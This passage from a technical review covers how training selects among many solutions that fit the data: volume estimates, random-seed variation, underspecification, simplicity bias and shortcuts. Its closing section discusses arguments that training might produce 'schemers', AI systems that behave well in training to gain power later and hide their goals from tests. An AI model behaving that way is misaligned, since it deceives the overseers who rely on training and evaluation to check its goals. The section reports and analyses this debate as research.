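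Making the networks wider improved the results of SGD but barely changed those of guess and check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width also helped random networks. The two groups disagree because they corrected the loss for the size of the weights in different ways. With Peleg and Hein's preferred correction, the trend reverses. Their main conclusions are based on average test accuracy, which does not depend on the correction.

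*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the answer depends on the network's shape in matrix factorisation. As the factors become wider, the entries of a random product approach independent normal random variables. Measurements of some entries then carry no information about the others, and guess and check does no better than a single random draw. The proof covers linear and tanh activations, among others. But an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from a small initialisation recovers the matrix in a two-layer linear case, so the volume hypothesis is false in that case.

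Depth has the opposite effect, because a product of many random matrices is usually close to rank 1. If the true matrix also has rank 1, almost every random product that fits enough measurements is close to it. Alexander and colleagues saw both trends in experiments with 5-by-5 matrices and 15 measurements. Depth helps only if the true matrix resembles a typical random product, which may be why deeper random networks predicted worse in Peleg and Hein's experiments on images.

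### More training data narrows the gap

Measurements of volume on larger problems had supported the hypothesis. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) found that the most abundant solutions to a small spiral-classification problem had very high test accuracy. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured volume on four tasks and found that the most abundant solutions predicted at least as well as those from SGD, although the advantage was smaller in wide networks.

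Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the results conflict because the guess-and-check experiments used so few training examples. They studied networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images in ten classes. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy:

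1. Flip a few random weights and compute the new accuracies.
2. Accept the change with a probability equal to the estimated count for the old combination divided by that for the new one, or always if this ratio exceeds 1.
3. Raise the estimate for the current combination, which makes the walk less likely to return there.

Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. The longest run took 645 hours. These are the results for the smallest of the three networks, in percent of test images classified correctly:

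| Training images | Digits, random weights | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random weights | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The "random weights" columns give the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit the training data perfectly. Pakman and colleagues made 12 comparisons across three architectures, two datasets, and training with and without small batches. Gradient training's advantage over random weights shrank in all 12 as the number of training images rose from 30 to 300. From 300 to 600 images, it shrank in eight and grew in four. At 600 images it was still between 5 and 14 percentage points.

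The gap in percentage points shrinks partly because all the accuracies rise. For the digits in the table, random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600, so the gap narrowed only in percentage points. For the clothing images, it narrowed by both measures, with the error ratio falling from 1.7 to 1.4. Mingard and colleagues found no advantage for SGD at 10,000 images, which fits the broader trend, but their task had only two classes and they used an approximate posterior.

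### Measuring the volume around one network

For larger networks, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the volume of the neighbourhood around a single trained solution. The method starts at the trained weights and moves in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount. The distance travelled is the radius r in that direction. With n weights, the volume of the neighbourhood is a known constant times the average of rⁿ over all directions. With two weights, this is the formula for area, π times the average of r².

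In many dimensions, a few long directions account for almost all of the volume. For a model with 31 million weights, increasing the radius by 1% multiplies rⁿ by about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰. Random directions almost always miss the longest ones, so the estimate is usually far too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They find these directions from the gradient statistics that Adam already stores.

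Some changes to the weights never affect the predictions, such as changes to the weights attached to a pixel that is always blank. The ordinary volume of the neighbourhood is then infinite, so Scherlis and Belrose usually measure the probability that the initialisation distribution assigns to it. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability at 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million.

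They then compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. One was trained normally, and the other had an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images, so it fitted its training data but predicted new images badly. The second network's neighbourhood was larger than the first's for much of training, but became smaller after about 30,000 steps, around the time the second network began to overfit, and was smaller at the end of training.

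This result supports one part of the volume hypothesis, that solutions which predict badly take up less volume. It doesn't show that training reaches solutions in proportion to their volume, because Scherlis and Belrose didn't count how often training reached each kind. A neighbourhood also leaves out distant weight settings that compute the same function, such as those with reordered neurons.

Scherlis and Belrose themselves doubt that training draws weights exactly from the posterior. Near a minimum, gradient descent removes differences along steep directions much faster than along shallow ones, so the final weights do not follow the posterior distribution. They find it more plausible that volume determines which of several separate low-loss regions training reaches. To test this, they propose measuring the set of initial weights from which training leads to each behaviour.

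### Typical and atypical solutions

Statistical physicists call a solution typical if it is drawn uniformly from all the weight settings that classify the training data correctly. Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* that minimising an ordinary training loss gives atypical solutions. The cross-entropy loss, for example, favours solutions with a large margin, whereas uniform sampling is equally likely to draw any solution, however small its margin.

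When a network has many weights, most solutions can be ones that only barely classify the training data correctly. Shrinking a 1,000-dimensional region by 1% in every direction leaves only 0.004% of its volume, so nearly all of the region lies close to its boundary. If the overall size of the weights is fixed, the boundary of the solution set is where a small change in the weights would misclassify some training example. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD's solutions had larger margins than random ones.

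Zambon and colleagues sampled the solutions of a network with one hidden layer in which each neuron receives a separate part of the input. They gave each weight setting w a probability proportional to e^(−U(w)/T), where U is the training loss plus a squared-weight penalty and T acts as a temperature. At low temperature, the sampler mostly draws weights with low loss.

When the network had barely enough weights to fit the data, the low-loss region had narrow spikes, which helped gradient descent but could trap the sampler. With many more weights than examples, the region became flat and easy to sample. The main experiments used random labels, so they show the shape of the solution set but not how well the solutions predict.

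Gradient training can also end at solutions that are worse than typical ones. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) compares grokking to a liquid that cools too fast and sets as a glass. Gradient-based optimisers can lower the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in a solution that fits the training data but does not generalise, even though generalising solutions occupy more volume. An optimiser based on Wang–Landau sampling found generalising solutions without the delay seen in grokking. These solutions had large weights, which is further evidence that grokking does not require the weights to shrink.

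*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had all learned modular arithmetic. After also memorising some noisy data, the networks sampled by volume kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW fell to about 75%. Two solutions with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how much of it they keep after further training.

### Volume depends on how weights are drawn

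Weight space has no single natural measure of volume. Suppose a model has one weight w between 0 and 1, and every value below 0.1 fits the data. If w is uniform, the solutions occupy 10% of the space. If the model uses w = u², with u uniform between 0 and 1, they occupy 32%, although the model can compute the same functions. A claim about volume therefore needs a stated distribution of weights, usually the one used for initialisation.

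In the single-neuron example, changing only the spread of the bias b changes the posterior. When all three weights have the same spread, the constant function has a posterior probability of 74%. If b is almost always close to zero, that probability falls to 50%, while "x₂" and "x₂ and not x₁" rise to 25% each. If b is usually much larger than the other weights, the constant function's probability approaches 100%.

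The choice of distribution for the random weights matters more for some networks than for others. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that it made little difference to their ReLU networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, showed that it matters greatly for deep tanh networks. When they raised the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8, random ten-layer networks with seven binary inputs computed complex functions much more often.

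Even at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were each about 10²⁵ times as likely as an average one. Simple functions were still unlikely as a group, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each added unit of complexity. If each unit also halves a function's probability, every level of complexity is equally likely overall, which is close to what happened at a standard deviation of 1. If each unit lowers the probability by only a third, each level is 4/3 times as likely as the one below, and a level 50 units higher is about 1.8 million times as likely.

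Training preserved this difference. Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained networks from 1,000 random starts on half of the 128 possible inputs, with targets of varying complexity. Networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 usually learned functions simpler than the target, while those with a standard deviation of 8 usually learned more complex ones and made more errors on simple targets.

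This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the prior and the trained functions changed with it. But larger initial weights also move gradient descent towards the kernel regime, and the experiment does not show how much of the change came from each cause. The two causes are easier to separate in Peleg and Hein's ReLU networks, where rescaling the weights leaves the prior over classifications unchanged. SGD's accuracy still rose with a better initialisation in those networks, so volume cannot explain that improvement.

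## Does the selected solution generalise to new data?

Two networks can fit the same training data and score equally well on new data, yet give different answers for many individual inputs. Their disagreement is the share of new inputs on which their answers differ.

Suppose two networks each label the same 100 new photographs as cats or dogs, and each gets 90 right. With only two labels, the networks agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their disagreement depends on how many mistakes they share:

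| Photographs both get wrong | Photographs only one gets wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 18 | 18% |
| 0 | 20 | 20% |

If each network's ten mistakes fell on random photographs, we would expect one shared mistake and disagreement on 18% of the photographs. Real networks usually share more mistakes, because some photographs are hard for all of them.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) cites earlier findings that two separately trained networks disagree about as often as each is wrong, as in the second row. With two labels, this follows if the runs are calibrated as a group, meaning, for example, that 70% of the photographs that 70% of runs label "cat" really are cats. On these photographs, a randomly chosen run is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, and two randomly chosen runs disagree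 with the same probability. If the two rates always matched, researchers could estimate a network's error rate without knowing any correct answers.

### Luck on the test set

Much of the variation in test scores between seeds is luck. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best network beat the worst by 1.4 points. To check whether the high-scoring networks were really better, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The top quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

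The reason is that mistakes on different images are almost independent across runs. For example, 36.2% of the networks labelled one image correctly and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If the two events were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. If errors on all images were independent, each with its own error rate, the standard deviation in test accuracy would be 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Subtracting the variances gives an estimated standard deviation in the networks' true accuracy of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points.

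For binary classification with calibrated runs, Jordan derives that the variance in test error across runs is approximately the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 test examples, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, so two equally good runs can easily differ by one point.

This variation is harmless to someone who cares only about average accuracy. It matters more in individual cases, because the seed determines whether a network labels that first image correctly, and so would determine the diagnosis if the image were a medical scan.

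Jordan found two situations in which seeds do differ in quality. The first is when fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on a new task, is unstable. For the larger version of BERT, an early language model, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 2.08 points, ten times the figure for the smaller version. The second is when the test data are of a different type from the training data. Classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs varied by 0.034 points on similar photographs but by 0.257 points on sketches.

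*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) recommends trying several seeds and keeping the one that scores best on validation data, as for any other training setting. Jordan's results suggest that this barely helps for a fully trained image classifier, although it can help with the larger BERT model. It could also hurt performance if the model will be used on a different type of data.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

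D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied what happens when the data change. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. This is a stronger condition than having many solutions that fit the training data, because researchers cannot use held-out performance to choose between the models either.

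They trained 50 image classifiers of a standard type, ResNet-50, from different seeds. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, BiT, 30 times. They tested both groups on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings:

| Networks | Error on ImageNet | Disagreement on ImageNet | Error on ObjectNet | Disagreement on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
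| ResNet-50 | 24.1% | 16.0% | 74.1% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 13.8% | 6.4% | 48.0% | 25.3% |

Disagreement was well below the error rate in all four cases, so it would underestimate the error. The gap was proportionally largest for BiT, possibly because its runs all started from the same pretrained weights and so shared more mistakes.

Two ResNets classified about half of the ObjectNet images differently, yet their accuracy typically differed by only a few tenths of a point. Accuracy varied more on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test, and a network's ordinary test score barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated images.

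D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in systems meant for practical use. Ten classifiers of eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from their training data than on images from familiar types. In BERT models that score sentence similarity, the seed affected how strongly the model associated occupations with gender. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while the models' test scores stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

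In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the output layer's initial weights and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and any two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

They then tested pairs such as "The judge thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the judge", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A model can do well on the standard test by predicting that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words, but this prediction is always wrong for the swapped pairs.

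According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues found that models that used syntax and models that relied on shared words lay in separate low-loss regions of weight space. The seed therefore seems to have led fine-tuning to one kind of solution or the other.

### Language models pretrained from several seeds

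More recent studies repeat all of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new runs to the existing one at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar across random seeds, and only two of the 50 runs stood out, both with sudden jumps in their training loss.

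The individual answers were less stable. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. If each question has four equally popular answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a score of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that language models trained with different random seeds assign to every possible next word. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then became less alike as they began to use context, even though all of them kept getting better at predicting text. Models can improve while growing less alike. For example, if a word's correct probability is 50% and two models both start at 10%,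 they might move to 30% and 70%, which are closer to the correct value but further from each other.

The larger models later became more alike again, while the smallest models ended about as different from one another as they had been at the start. Models differed most on rare words.

In small models, the seed can also decide whether a skill appears at all. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, 2026) tested whether models with the same range of sizes could continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to, but all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The skill appeared abruptly when parts of the network called attention heads learned which earlier words to attend to. Copying these attention patterns into the model's previous checkpoint recovered most of the skill,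 which suggests that the model had mainly lacked these patterns.

An average over seeds can hide a split between runs that succeed and runs that fail. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last layers of a 500-million-parameter language model at random 80 times, each time retraining the model on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the models scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format, while the others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. A model three times as large always learned the format from the same mixture. Increasing a model's size can therefore gradually raise the probability of success, even though each run either succeeds or fails.

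Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores between 54.0% and 54.5%, although their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between eight training runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models. The differences were still substantial when the order of the data was fixed and only the initial weights changed.

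### Differences that ordinary tests miss

Some differences between seeds appear only after further training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so the models had to infer its location from these facts. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test mixed the two groups.

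The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that scored at least 30%, and one or two would be expected if the 27 were picked at random. Neither the initial weights nor the data order alone explained success, since combining a successful run's initial weights with another run's data order did not reliably produce a successful model.

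Yang and Park traced the difference to each network's internal map of the cities. Training two poor models to copy a good model's internal representation raised their accuracy on the mixed test to 28% and 27%, while training them to copy its outputs left accuracy at about 7%. Close agreement on the pretraining text therefore did not show that two models had learned equally useful maps.

Models can generalise differently even when they start from the same weights. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition model six times from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and which neurons dropout switched off. On recordings similar to the training data, the share of words the models got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more diverse collection, it varied by 8.57 points,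 and the model that was best on the familiar recordings was the worst. Switching dropout off removed only a small part of the variation in how unequally the models performed across groups of speakers, so most of that variation probably came from the order of the data.

Training on a more varied dataset with about twice as much speech, including harder recordings, reduced the seed's influence on these inequalities but did not eliminate it.

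### Are simple solutions more likely to be right?

Most of these networks do well on new data that resembles their training data, even though many other solutions that fit the training data would do badly. A popular explanation is that training is biased towards simple solutions, and that simple solutions tend to be accurate. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, August 2026) argues that the second claim lacks support.

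Classical learning theory does justify one kind of simplicity, which belongs to the set of functions that a learner can choose from. A function that is wrong on a share ε of cases fits n random examples perfectly with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If the learner can choose from N functions, the chance that any function with an error above ε fits is at most N·e^(−εn). Setting this chance to 5% gives

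ε = (ln N + ln 20)/n.

With 1,000 functions and 1,000 examples, ε is about 1%. So with 95% confidence, every function that fits all the examples is wrong on at most about 1% of new cases. This guarantee holds however complicated the individual functions are, provided the learner fixed the list of functions before seeing the data.

Low training error does not guarantee low error on new data for neural networks, because they can fit too many different functions. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image classifiers can fit even random labels, from which there is nothing to learn. When labels are noisy, the two errors can also differ however much training data there is. If the best possible rule mislabels 10% of examples, a network that fits every training label has zero training error but at least 10% error on new data, so any reason to trust it must come from something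 other than its training error.

The newer explanation relies on a preference among individual functions. Gradient descent selects one of the solutions that fit the data, for example the one with the smallest norm. Researchers describe this preference as a form of Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that an implicit bias determines which solution is selected, but they know of no theorem showing that individually simple functions are more accurate. They also point out that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, but varying it is enough to separate arbitrarily large sets of suitably placed points in every possible way.

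One known type of theorem comes close. Give each function f a weight P(f) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The argument above then shows that, with 95% confidence, any function that fits has an error of at most

(ln(1/P(f)) + ln 20)/n.

With 1,000 examples, this limit is 1.7% for a function with a weight of one in a million, but 69% for one with a weight of 10⁻³⁰⁰, which is too high to be useful. The weights could come from the prior over functions in the last section, which gives simple functions much more weight than complex ones.

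The guarantee holds whether or not the world is simple, but it does not favour simple functions. If we had given the large weights to bizarre functions, a bizarre function that fitted the data would have the same guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that bounds of this kind are tight only if functions with large weights fit the data, which is an assumption about the problem. Explaining why a network generalises does require that assumption. For a particular trained network, however, we can check the fit directly, so the guarantee can hold even if nobody knows why such a function fits.

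Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several reasons why simple functions might fit real data. The world may be simple, though they find this too general to explain much. The way people collect and organise data may create simple patterns. The explanation may also differ from one field to another. For instance, Batterman and Woodward argued in 2025 that photographs have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to finding.

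Some evidence supports the third option. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. In experiments by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, networks with a strong bias towards simple functions did well when the target was simple but tended to oversimplify complex targets.

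### When the simple solution is a shortcut

The two-weight example from earlier sections shows how the same preference can help or harm. The training input is (1, 2) and its target is 5. Suppose the new input is (1, −2), whose features have opposite signs. The correct output is 5 if only the first feature matters and −5 if only the second does.

| Solution | How training reaches it | Output for (1, −2) |
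|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Linear model, starting from zero | −3 |
| (0, 2.5) | Squared weights, in the limit of a tiny start | −5 |
| (3.4, 0.8) | Linear model, starting from (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| (5, 0) | Two layers, dominant first layer, starting from (3, 0) | 5 |

All four solutions fit the training example exactly. The small-norm and sparse solutions rely mostly on the second feature because it is larger. This helps on new data if the second feature is the real cause, but it is a shortcut that can fail if the feature only happened to accompany the real cause during training.

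The seed can also affect predictions on new data. If the linear model's starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about 5% of runs give a positive output for (1, −2). With a standard deviation of 2, about 20% do. Starting close to zero makes the sign of the output more consistent across runs, but that sign is wrong if the second feature is a shortcut.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues joined each photograph of a car or truck to a handwritten 0 or 1 that always matched the type of vehicle. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made almost no difference. Combining several networks did not solve the problem, because they all relied on the same easy feature.

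In that experiment, comparing seeds would not have revealed the shortcut. BERT's reliance on shared words was easier to notice because it varied between runs.

More training data of the same kind does not always remove a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so ignoring them would have lowered the classifier's score on similar data. The training data therefore favoured the wrong solution, whereas in underspecified cases the better solution scores as well as the shortcut, so training can reach it without losing accuracy.

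### Counting arguments about learned goals

The same problem arises for the goals of advanced AI systems, since several goals could lead to the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour later. In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith considers "schemers", systems that behave well during training to help them gain power afterwards.

One argument for expecting schemers is that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still score highly, because behaving well in training would serve that goal. A system that behaves well for its own sake needs fairly specific goals to score highly. More of the possible high-scoring systems are therefore schemers, so training seems more likely to produce one.

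In the strict version of this argument, every possible system is equally likely. Carlsmith relies mainly on a "hazy" version, in which the large number of possible schemers is only a reason to take them seriously unless something about training favours other systems. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that training an advanced, goal-pursuing system with ordinary methods would produce a schemer.

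Belrose and Pope replied in 2024, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. For the functions of seven binary inputs in the last section, if the training data give the answers for 64 of the 128 possible inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions fit, one for each way of answering the other 64. If all of these functions were equally likely, a trained network would get half of the new answers right on average, with about a 1 in 26,000 chance of getting at least three quarters right. Real networks often do much better, so training does not select all fitting functions with equal probability. Belrose and Pope see no better reason to assume that it selects all goals with equal probability. They also doubt that a network has a separate goal component into which training could place any goal.

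Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, responded that a sound counting argument should count the ways to implement each function, not the functions themselves. Simple functions have more implementations, so this count does not predict that networks fail to generalise. This argument is essentially the volume hypothesis applied to goals.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Suppose one intended goal and 1,000 others would all produce good behaviour in training. If every goal is equally likely, the chance that training selects an unintended one is 99.9%. If each unintended goal occupies a ten-thousandth as much weight space as the intended one, and training selects goals in proportion to their volume, the chance is about 9%. If training does not follow either rule, neither figure applies. In the single-neuron example, gradient descent never reached two of the four functions that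 fitted the data.

The strict argument therefore assumes an even spread over possible systems, and Hubinger's version assumes a spread over implementations. The hazy version does not specify a measure, so the number of possible goals gives it little support without evidence about what training favours. Belrose and Pope's example refutes the assumption of an even spread over functions, but it does not show that training favours the intended goal. A preference for simplicity could favour a schemer if an unintended goal were easier to represent, although a schemer would also need extra machinery to plan its deception.

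The experiments with many seeds support the premise that good training performance does not determine later behaviour, but they do not establish how likely a given behaviour is in general. In Yang and Park's experiment, 216 of the 278 models scored too low on the mixed test to count as generalising, whereas all ten of Baherwani and colleagues' models at each of the two largest sizes learned the repetition task. Measuring how likely training is to produce a particular goal would require tests on which systems with different goals behave differently, and a scheming system would have a reason to hide the difference.
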